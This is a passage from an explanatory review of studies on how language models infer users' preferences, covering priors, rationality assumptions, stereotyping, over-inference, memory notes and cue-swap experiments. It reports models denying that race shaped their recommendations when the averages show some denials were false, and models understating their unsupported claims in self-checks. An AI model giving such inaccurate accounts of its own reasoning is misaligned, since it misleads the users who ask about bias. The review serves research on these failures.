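When the language model was given a profile of the user, its prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed one. The largest gain, in London, slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse there than picking randomly from four options. Agentic-Priors was more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets and less accurate on one. Having the same language model predict choices directly was never significantly better, and in London it was 18 points worse.

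Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a developer would have to survey to get an equally good prior. Measured by log-loss, it was about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it was about six at most, except for beer, where it was about 65. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

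Adding a profile of the individual often helped little. It clearly helped for Swiss travel, London trips and beer, where the profile included facts such as travel class, car ownership or the kind of beer the person usually bought. For credit cards, the profile contained only age, gender and income, and it lowered the language model's accuracy by a statistically significant 3 points. The population model gained almost nothing from the same three facts, so the language model seems to have inferred more from them than they could support, as one would expect from stereotyping. Profiles of car buyers didn't improve the language model's accuracy, even though they included practical details about daily mileage and access to charging.

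### American and Chinese car buyers

The American and Chinese car buyers answered the same survey, so their results offer a rough test for cultural skew. In log-loss, where lower is better, the priors compared as follows:

| Prior | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Language model, task only | 0.962 | 1.077 |
| Language model, with profile | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Population model, no profile | 0.797 | 0.985 |

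When the language model received the buyer's profile, its prior did better than an uninformed prior in the United States and worse in China. The shortfall in China was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the model received only a description of the task. Measured by accuracy, the prior with the profile was significantly better than the uninformed one in both countries.

Chinese buyers were also harder to predict. Even the population model, fitted to hundreds of buyers from the same country, lowered the log-loss by only 0.12 in China, compared with 0.30 in the United States. The task-only prior achieved 20% of the possible reduction for Chinese buyers and 46% for Americans. Some of the gap therefore remains after allowing for the difference in difficulty, but with 100 test users per country it may be due to chance.

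The survey's age is another possible explanation. People answered it in 2012 and 2013, but the prompts gave no year. Electric cars have since become common in China, so a model that described today's Chinese buyers correctly could have scored badly.

Qwen3-32B comes from a Chinese company, so it does not fit well with the simplest account of cultural skew, in which a Western company trains a model mostly on Western text. But the prompts were in English, and a Chinese company's model can still learn a lot from English text. Arcanjo and colleagues tested other language models on the American buyers but not the Chinese ones, so nobody knows whether the gap is particular to Qwen. The scores also don't show the direction of the errors. Cultural skew would be a much stronger explanation if the model's stated trade-offs for Chinese buyers resembled those of real American buyers.

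### Assuming that people choose rationally

To learn from a choice, a model needs a likelihood as well as a prior, so it has to predict how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. The classic rational rule is to take the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A sure $5 and an even chance of $10 have the same expected value, but many people prefer the sure money.

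When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions followed the rule much less closely but also matched people's choices less well. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

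Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer preferences from choices. In one version, someone picks one of several bags of sweets, and the observer judges how much that person likes a particular sweet. Choosing it over two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which followed a rational model almost perfectly. People, too, interpret one another as more rational than they are, so a user who saw the assistant's reasoning might find a mistaken inference natural.

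This assumption distorts the likelihood by making each choice look like stronger evidence than it is. In the hotel example, guests who want quiet choose out of town 75% of the time, and the rest do so 25% of the time. If the assistant assumes 95% and 5% instead, each out-of-town choice multiplies the odds that the guest wants quiet by 19 rather than 3. After two such choices, the assistant is 95% sure that the guest wants quiet, but it should be 32% sure. Of 1,000 guests, about 28 who want quiet and 59 who want the centre would make those two choices, so most of the guests it confidently sends out of town would rather be in the centre.

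The error can also worsen a skew toward what most people want. If a guest who wants quiet books a central hotel first, the odds against quiet should rise from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1. The assistant instead raises them to 361 to 1, as if it had squared the prior odds.

A likelihood can also leave out a motive. Insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average, and people buy it because they dislike risk. An assistant that assumes everyone maximises expected value might instead conclude that the buyer thinks an accident is likely.

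Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones predict people better. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes this progress but finds that models still reach their own choices differently from people. For instance, their sensitivity to price is more stable than people's. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) shows that information about the person can greatly change a model's predictions. Given only a question about how someone would travel, a model predicted public transport in all 44 cases. Adding the person's earlier conversation moved its predictions towards the car and closer to what people had chosen. On several other problems the conversation made little difference, and for some of these the predictions were already accurate.

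### What the model would choose and what the user wants

When a user gives little information, an assistant may rely on its estimate of what most people would choose, or on what it would choose itself. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o both to choose between gambles and to predict other people's choices. Its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rational rule, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94, so the two must correlate with each other at 0.7 or more. But this is weak evidence that the model attributes its own preferences to people, because it could have calculated the expected value in both cases.

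Shopping makes a better test, because no formula gives the right answer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and gave three models the same eight products in each of several categories. They told the models that the shopper had not specified any requirements, and asked for something that would suit "a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler.

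The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show which model came closest to real shoppers. But the models received the same request about the same typical person, and their different answers can't all be right. Their choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page, which has nothing to do with the shopper. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be chosen. The columns chosen most often differed between models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and the products it chose most often changed as well. A shopper who gives the same assistant the same request could therefore get different products after an update, even if what shoppers want hasn't changed.

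The models gave great weight to signs of general approval. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of buying a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating websites similarly relied on star ratings, bestseller badges and discounts when they had no instructions about the user's values. When given such instructions, they often mentioned the value in their reasoning but then chose whatever was prominent on the page. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, telling the models to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but telling them to ignore position had little effect.

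*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared human participants with simulated shoppers on the same shopping tasks. Duplicates made up 45% of the simulated shoppers' selections and 23% of the people's. An assistant that chooses from such a narrow range will tend to miss people with less common tastes, even if the products it picks most often are popular.

A model's default can also differ from one task to another. GPT-4o followed expected value in Liu and colleagues' gambles, neither seeking nor avoiding risk. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), auction agents given no instructions about risk set minimum prices much like those of agents told to avoid it. A default measured in one task may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's default in another.

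None of these studies asks one model three questions about the same items (what it would choose, what most people would choose, and what a barely described user would want) and then checks the answers against real choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) makes part of that comparison. In the study, 267 American adults chose between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions, and 74% with the earlier choices. Two well-selected earlier choices improved its predictions as much as the instructions did. A check with GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

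Accuracy tended to be lower for people whose choices departed more from expected utility theory. Under that theory, people can dislike risk but must treat probabilities consistently. Ellis and Huang counted up to four departures from it in each person's early choices. Their regression implies that the assistant's accuracy is 77% from written instructions and 78% from past choices for someone with no departures, compared with 61% and 68% for someone with all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more departures have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Some may have chosen more erratically, which would make them hard for any assistant to predict.

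Participants could not reliably tell which source of information served them better. When the two sources differed in accuracy and participants had to pick one for the agent to use, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to recognise when a user's stated preferences do not settle what to do. An agent built on such a model may fill the gap with its own default without noticing, and present the result as the user's preference.

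## Tests on simulated users whose preferences are known

Experimenters set a simulated user's preferences or profile in advance, so they don't have to infer what the user wants from its choices, as they do with real people. They can also make some simulated users unusual on purpose and measure whether an assistant serves those users worse. However, they also decide how common each kind of user is, which can change the result.

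### Learning a traveller's preferences over five rounds

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) adapted the flight-booking task of Lin and colleagues so that the assistant sees a traveller's choices but no messages. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each scaled from 0 to 1. As in the original task, a traveller gives each feature one of five weights between −1 and 1, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. This gives 625 combinations of weights, or 624 without the traveller who is indifferent to everything.

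In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. After every round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

A small program written for comparison, the Bayesian Assistant, applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with equal probability on all 624 travellers and, after each choice, rules out those who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight that best suits the average preferences of the travellers who remain. It was 58% accurate after one round and 81% after five.

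The language models learned much less. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both one round and five. Gemini 1.5 Pro finished at 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini at 42%. Neither giving Gemma 30 rounds nor asking it to reason step by step made much difference. These models are old (both of Google's date from 2024), so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

Besides struggling to learn the traveller's preferences, Gemma had trouble working out which flight suited a known set of preferences, a problem unrelated to its priors. When the researchers told it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

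People found the task hard too. The researchers recruited 720 participants to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated travellers, and the participants were 47% accurate after five rounds. They tended to recommend the cheapest flight when they had little evidence. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the same shortcut in models without special training, which often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

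### One round in numbers

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to choose among three flights for a traveller it knows nothing about. The numbers in brackets show roughly where each feature falls on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Departure | Duration | Stops | Price | Value to a bargain hunter | Value to someone who avoids stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm (0.5) | 2 h 30 min (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | $370 (0.3) | −0.60 | −0.55 |
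| 10:00 pm (1.0) | 4 h 24 min (0.2) | 0 (0) | $730 (0.7) | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| 3:36 pm (0.6) | 16 h 6 min (0.8) | 0 (0) | $900 (0.9) | −1.30 | −0.40 |

The last two columns show what each flight is worth to two possible travellers. The bargain hunter weights price at −1 and duration and stops at −0.5 each. The $370 flight is therefore worth (−0.5 × 0.1) + (−0.5 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.3) = −0.60, which is better than the alternatives. The other traveller weights stops at −1, duration at −0.5 and price at 0, and would choose the $730 flight.

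The model recommended the $370 flight, but the traveller preferred the $730 one. About 180 of the 624 possible travellers would have made that choice. Of these, 77% like late departures, compared with 40% of all travellers, because the $730 flight leaves last. Only 32% like cheap fares, compared with 40% of all travellers, and only 14% have the strongest preference for them. When the user asks the model to estimate their preference for price in a continuation of the example, it gives a 70% probability to the strongest preference for cheap fares, although the user has just turned down a flight that was about half the price of the one they chose.

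That answer is far too confident for a simulated traveller, but it could be reasonable for a real one. Travellers who like expensive flights are only about 1.5 times as likely to make this choice as those who like cheap ones, so by the odds calculation, one such choice should barely change a prior that strongly favours cheap fares.

### Accuracy falls as travellers depart from the prior

To find out what the models assumed before seeing any choices, Qiu and colleagues asked them questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" For Gemma, they used the probability the model gave to each of the five answers. Google doesn't publish these probabilities for Gemini, so they asked it to state a percentage for each answer. They then combined the results for the four features as if each preference were independent, so the combined estimate can't reflect, for example, a belief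 that people who want short flights are usually willing to pay more.

Gemini's prior favoured cheap, short flights that leave early in the day, but it was fairly spread out and left some probability for other tastes. Qiu and colleagues think this prior plausibly matches what most flyers want. Gemma's prior put most of its probability on "no preference" for three of the features and moderately favoured fewer stops.

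Gemma may not use its stated prior when it recommends flights. After five rounds, the researchers worked out which flight Gemma's stated estimates favoured, and Gemma recommended that flight only 46% of the time. Recommendations derived from the stated estimates were also more accurate than Gemma's own (48% compared with 37%).

Even so, Gemma's stated prior helped predict which travellers it would serve badly. Qiu and colleagues first rescaled each traveller's four weights, because a traveller with −1 for every feature makes the same choices as one with −0.5 for every feature. They then measured the straight-line distance between these weights and the average of Gemma's prior, and used a regression to relate that distance to Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

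Gemma's accuracy fell by 10.46 percentage points for each extra unit of distance from the prior, and the distances ranged from about 0 to 2. For a traveller half a unit further from the prior than average, Gemma's predicted accuracy is about 32%, slightly worse than picking at random. Its average of 37% therefore seems to combine better-than-chance accuracy for some travellers with worse-than-chance accuracy for others.

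For the Bayesian Assistant, the same regression gave a slope of +1.01, so unusual travellers were at no disadvantage. A copy of Gemma that Qiu and colleagues trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant had a slope of +1.48. They measured each distance from the model's own prior.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's assumptions about people can harm those who do not fit them, but it comes from one small model, Gemma, that barely beat chance. Gemma's stated prior was nearly neutral about everything except stops, so the distance between that prior and a traveller's preferences probably depends mostly on how the traveller feels about stops. The researchers did not report the same regression for Gemini, whose prior looks more like a belief about ordinary people.

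In one example from the paper, the traveller's preferences are far from Gemma's prior, and both Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant do poorly at first. After a few rounds, the Bayesian Assistant converges on the traveller's true preferences, but Gemma still gives high probability to preferences that the traveller's choices have contradicted.

### Why the same models did well with real travellers

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each person rated their own preferences for the four features and then chose among three flights five times. The untrained models performed well above chance before they saw any choices but did not improve as they saw more.

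The same assumptions can explain both the good results with people and the poor results in the simulation. Of the 624 simulated travellers, 250 like expensive flights and 250 like cheap ones, so assuming that everyone wants a cheap flight is wrong as often as it is right. Most of the real participants, however, said they preferred cheaper flights. When the researchers kept only the simulated travellers whose preferences matched those stated by participants, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%.

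The simulation therefore makes odd travellers as common as ordinary ones and exaggerates how often a conventional prior leads to a mistake. It is better evidence of what happens to people for whom the prior is wrong. Few real customers may like late, expensive flights, but an assistant that fails to learn from their choices will keep offering them cheap morning flights.

Feedback from people could make an untrained model less accurate. The researchers tested the models on new sets of flights and worked out the right answers from each participant's stated preferences. Untrained Gemma started ahead of the trained models and the Bayesian Assistant because its initial guess was good, but it could not use evidence, and its accuracy declined over the rounds.

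People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, which limits how well a model could do in the human tests. Qiu and colleagues broke down the results by how consistently participants chose, but did not report separate results for those with unusual preferences.

### Training a model on the guesses of a Bayesian program

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 dialogues in which the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations. They call this Bayesian teaching. The teacher is often wrong in the early rounds, when it has little evidence. Other copies of the models learned from dialogues in which the assistant always recommends the flight that the traveller wants. Accuracy after five rounds was as follows:

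| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes, but it produces better students than the always-correct teacher because its guesses reflect what the user's choices so far support. Nobody could derive the correct answer in the first round from the evidence, so imitating a teacher that gives it anyway teaches a model little about how to use evidence. The researchers also tested whether any kind of mistake would help by making the always-correct teacher recommend a wrong flight at random 40% of the time. The resulting model barely outperformed untrained Gemma.

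The skill carried over to tasks that the models had not practised. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at choosing real products in a simulated web shop. With human travellers, the trained models improved from round to round, unlike the untrained ones.

The teacher also needs a prior. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma with three versions of the Bayesian Assistant: one used Gemma's own stated prior, one gave every traveller equal probability, and one reversed Gemma's preferences. The resulting models scored 71%, 76% and 66% respectively. The equal prior did best because it matched the simulated travellers exactly, though it would not match real customers. Even training with the reversed prior nearly doubled Gemma's accuracy, so learning to update mattered more here than starting with the right prior.

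### What the training changed inside the models

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to examine the trained copies of Gemma. Linear probes are simple classifiers or regressions that read a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes could recover an estimate of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies. The estimates from the copy that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant were closer to the Assistant's own. The probes found no such signal in untrained Gemma.

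A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the model's activations directly. They averaged the activations from 500 dialogues in which the traveller clearly had a certain preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended this average into the model's activations during other dialogues. If a model acts on its estimate of the traveller's preferences, its recommendation should change only when the new preference calls for a different flight under Bayes' rule. With equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't, the copy trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses behaved correctly 77% of the time. The copy trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

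Tsvilodub and colleagues also used the probes' preference estimates to calculate the best flight directly. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained copy, to 86%, but by 9 points for the copy trained on correct answers, to 78%. So the copy trained on correct answers had learned information about travellers that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

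Better estimates explain part of the difference between the two copies. When the researchers inserted the Bayesian-trained copy's activations into the other copy, the latter's score on the intervention test rose from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%. They conclude that Bayesian training makes a model about as accurate as its internal estimates allow, without making it a genuine Bayesian decision maker. An assistant can therefore fail a person with an unusual preference either by never learning the preference or by registering it and still recommending the usual thing.

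### Claims about users that the facts do not support

Four numbers are enough to describe a simulated traveller, but everyday assistants write about people's homes, jobs and worries, often from only a few facts. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) studies over-inference, which means stating something about a user that the available facts do not support. Its test, MirageBench, has 150 artificial personas with 15 attributes each, but the model is given only three facts about each persona. For one persona, the facts are that the user works as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee.

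Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed six tasks for every persona, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, then picked out 143,616 claims about the users and checked each against the three facts.

On average, 25.9% of a model's claims restated a fact, and about a third were reasonable inferences. The other 41.6% had no support. Of all claims, 10.5% were stereotypes, such as that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design, and 31.1% were inventions, such as that the climber wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether each was unsupported.

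Some of the tasks almost require the model to invent details. The highest rate, 57.8%, was for the request "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like". A convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements, and three casual facts rarely include any. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they are planning a trip also counts as unsupported. The rate was 27.0% for choosing a gift, which is closer to ordinary goal inference because the model can rely on hobbies the user has mentioned.

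Models were far more careful when the researchers asked them to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. The models could often tell a sound inference from a guess, but they used this ability much less when they had something to write.

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to check its own answers. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 48.7% that way. Kimi-K2.5 classified 58.2% of its claims as unsupported, more than the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that classified fewer of their claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims. This pattern is uncertain with so few models, but a low self-reported rate does not guarantee accuracy.

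### Unsupported claims and false claims

The personas come in three groups of 50. Some fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and others go against them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The rest are neutral. One might expect the most trouble with people who defy stereotypes, but they had the lowest rate of unsupported claims:

| Personas | Stereotyped claims | Invented claims | All unsupported claims |
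|---|---|---|---|
| Fit stereotypes | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Go against stereotypes | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about personas who go against stereotypes than about those who fit them. One possible explanation is that the three facts already reveal what is unusual about the persona. A model given the facts that someone teaches kindergarten, knits and has just lifted 500 pounds has distinctive details to write about, and the usual picture of a teacher no longer fits.

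The score counts unsupported claims, whether or not they are true, so the result doesn't show that models understand unusual people better. If a model guesses that a nurse likes yoga, the guess counts as unsupported whether the nurse's full profile includes yoga or the nurse hates it, though the wrong guess could do the nurse much more harm.

The ranking could reverse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 30% of the unsupported claims about conventional personas are false, compared with 50% of those about unusual ones. False claims would then make up 13.4% of all claims about the conventional group and 18.5% of all claims about the unusual group.

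Claude also checked every claim against the full profile and marked it correct, partly correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Those marks could settle the question, but Sun and colleagues do not report how often claims contradicted the profile, either overall or for each group.

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does measure wrong answers. The researchers created 1,000 personas with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which emerge indirectly in long chat histories. For instance, a user who asks for help with an email might reveal a favourite cuisine in its text. The model then has to give an answer that suits this user, often by picking one of four reasonable options.

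To create preferences that fit or go against a stereotype, the researchers had GPT-5 write a preference for a given persona. They then showed GPT-5 only the preference and asked what sort of person would hold it. The preference fits the stereotype if GPT-5 describes someone similar to the persona, and goes against it if GPT-5 describes someone very different.

OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fit the stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on beliefs about the population instead of the individual's behaviour. The conversations contained evidence for all three kinds of preference, so an assistant using only that evidence should have done about equally well on each. Some of the gap could come from some preferences being clearer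 in the conversations than others. GPT-5 also decided which preferences counted as stereotypical, so the categories reflect a model's assumptions about people, which may differ from the public's.

The models also confused users' preferences with other people's, and were only 17.5% accurate when they had to tell them apart. A person who asks an assistant to polish a friend's message may therefore get recommendations based on the friend's tastes.

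Jiang and colleagues found that training could help here too. After they used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B to infer preferences from conversations, it scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat, a much larger model.

### Useful options that disappear

An assistant can also fail a user when all its facts are correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how giving a model a user's profile affects its advice. One risk, which they call preference narrowing, is that the model leaves out options that would have been useful to that user.

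The PRISK test pairs 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, the researchers pooled the suggestions that models gave to all the personas, which produced about 20 different suggestions on average. A language model then marked which suggestions would be useful to each persona, and human annotators agreed with its judgements about 84% of the time. The score is the share of a persona's useful suggestions that a model included in its answers to that persona.

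GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86.2% to 40.1%, and the average across 13 models fell from 81% to 43%. Wang and colleagues also asked some of the models to consider, before answering, whether the profile and earlier conversations were necessary. When GPT-5.4-mini had both, this raised its score only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no information about the user.

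A shorter list isn't always worse, because good advisers leave out acceptable options to concentrate on the best. PRISK doesn't score better choices higher. The profiles also listed ten attributes in full, including health and finances, which is more information than most assistants have about their users.

In a closer look at two of the requests, with 20 personas each, the personalised answer was narrower than the general one in 33 of 40 cases. The options left out also depended on the persona. For a question about common kinds of side income, personas aged 22 or under received more suggestions such as online surveys and fewer professional options. Female personas received more suggestions about selling crafts, and personas in poor physical health were less likely to be offered better-paid work such as consulting.

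This analysis covers a single question, and the researchers tested many combinations of attributes and suggestions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, users would find this kind of mistake especially hard to notice. A young person with the skills to work as a consultant would see a sensible list of small online jobs and couldn't tell from it that someone older would have received a different list.

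### Guesses that stay in memory

Many assistants now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If a model saves a guess as though it were a fact, the guess can influence every later answer. The model may also count the guess twice, first as its prior and then as evidence about the user.

Sun and colleagues explored this in a small pilot with two personas and eight rounds of conversation. In each round, a model received a new message and updated its notes. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15, mostly because it kept replacing old entries.

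The five models whose notes grew fastest removed no more than 5% of their entries per round. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In the second round, for example, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun, but the entry remained. Stereotypes can persist even after a user makes an explicit statement about themselves, so an indirect hint like this one may be unlikely to correct the notes.

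The pilot used only two personas, so it can't show how quickly such notes grow in general. The models were also told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. That helps explain the long lists, but not why the models failed to remove contradicted entries.

Sun and colleagues recommend that memory systems label each entry as stated by the user, inferred by the model from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could then treat its own guesses as tentative. Labels would not recover information that the memory leaves out. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests assistants that draw on a person's activity across several platforms, reports that written memory preserves broad, stable preferences well but can omit exact details and negative evidence. For example, it might record that a user often eats at restaurants but omit that they disliked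 the most popular one.

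## Changing one cue about who the user is

Simulated users are usually described by several facts, which makes it hard to tell which one led a model to its guess. A changed-cue experiment isolates one fact by keeping the request fixed, changing a single cue about the user, such as a name, a dialect or a disclosed diagnosis, and comparing the answers. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the comparison needs many answers to each version. If the answers differ consistently between versions, the cue must be the reason, because nothing else changed.

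Such an experiment can show that a cue matters and how much, but not that the changed answer is wrong for this user, because nobody has specified what the user wants. The experiment alone could not distinguish an assistant that gave the hotel guest's remark about working nights its proper weight from one that gave it too much, because both would respond to it. An assistant that ignored the remark would give identical answers and look perfectly fair, even though the remark was useful evidence.

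### Stated and implied race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven chatbots to recommend either American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They used a program to generate about 120,000 requests with varied budgets, test scores and preferences. Some of the imaginary users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only implied it, by mentioning something models link to a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or by using grammatical features of a dialect. The rest gave no racial cue.

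The researchers looked up the racial make-up of every recommended place in official statistics and averaged the share of people of the user's race. Stating the user's race raised this share strongly for Black, Hispanic and Asian users and hardly at all for White users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with that race had a smaller but consistently statistically significant effect. Dialect alone had little effect, and often not a statistically significant one.

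They then had the user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods each model recommended to Black users, grouped by how the model answered.

| Model | Answered that race mattered | Did not acknowledge race | No racial cue in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
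| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.4 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

Models nearly always acknowledged the influence of race when a Black user had stated it, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only implied it. The middle column therefore comes almost entirely from users who never stated their race. Models recommended these users neighbourhoods with a Black share 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than they did for users who gave no cue. For universities the difference was at most about 2 points, and for GPT-4o mini it was almost zero. These averages prove that some of the denials were false, but not which ones. A user who suspects a stereotype and asks about it will probably get a reassuring answer whether or not the suspicion is correct.

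White users received much the same places whether or not they revealed their race, so the recommendations given without that cue were not neutral but already resembled those for White users. Everyone else had to disclose something about themselves to get a different answer, and the recommendations could then become narrower. When Black users stated their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Black user who wanted their race taken into account could therefore still receive a short list built around the most typical choice for the group.

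The models' explanations also varied among users who had the same transport needs and differed only in dialect. The models stressed subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users. Kantharuban and colleagues found these patterns by listing the words most strongly linked to each group, so the patterns are better read as illustrations than as measured effects.

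### Names and presumed culture

A name can reach an assistant without the user intending it as information, for example through a CV or the assistant's memory. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures. They included the names in requests for everyday suggestions, measured how often the models' answers assumed a particular culture, and subtracted the rate for the same requests without a name. The subtraction matters because a model might recommend kimchi to anyone who asks about fermented food.

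Korean, Russian and Indian names had strong effects. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak ones, and answers sometimes referred to the culture less often when the name was included. Many Filipino and Brazilian names are also common in Spain or Portugal, so a model may fail to connect them with the Philippines or Brazil. A weak effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model avoids making assumptions about those users. Pawar and colleagues also found that models treated names shared by several cultures as if they belonged to one. A user with such a name may get suggestions based on the wrong culture, and even if the model picks the right one, the user may not follow its customs.

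### When interests outweigh a stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether users who say who they are avoid such guesses. They used 14,000 artificial conversations and three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated or omitted the user's age, gender, race or social class. In the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. These topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. In one example, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design.

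To find out what a model had assumed, the researchers added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and applied linear probes to the model's activations. They had trained the probes only on introductions that stated the user's identity, with no stereotypes in the training data. They also had the user ask direct questions ("What is my race?") and make indirect requests, such as for a story about a festival from "my culture".

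When the introduction didn't reveal the user's identity, the models inferred one from stereotypical topics. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Llama's figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. The inference was more apparent in their answers to indirect questions. For example, when asked for the festival story, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

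Stating an identity helped, but not always enough. The results for users whose interests clashed with their introduction were as follows:

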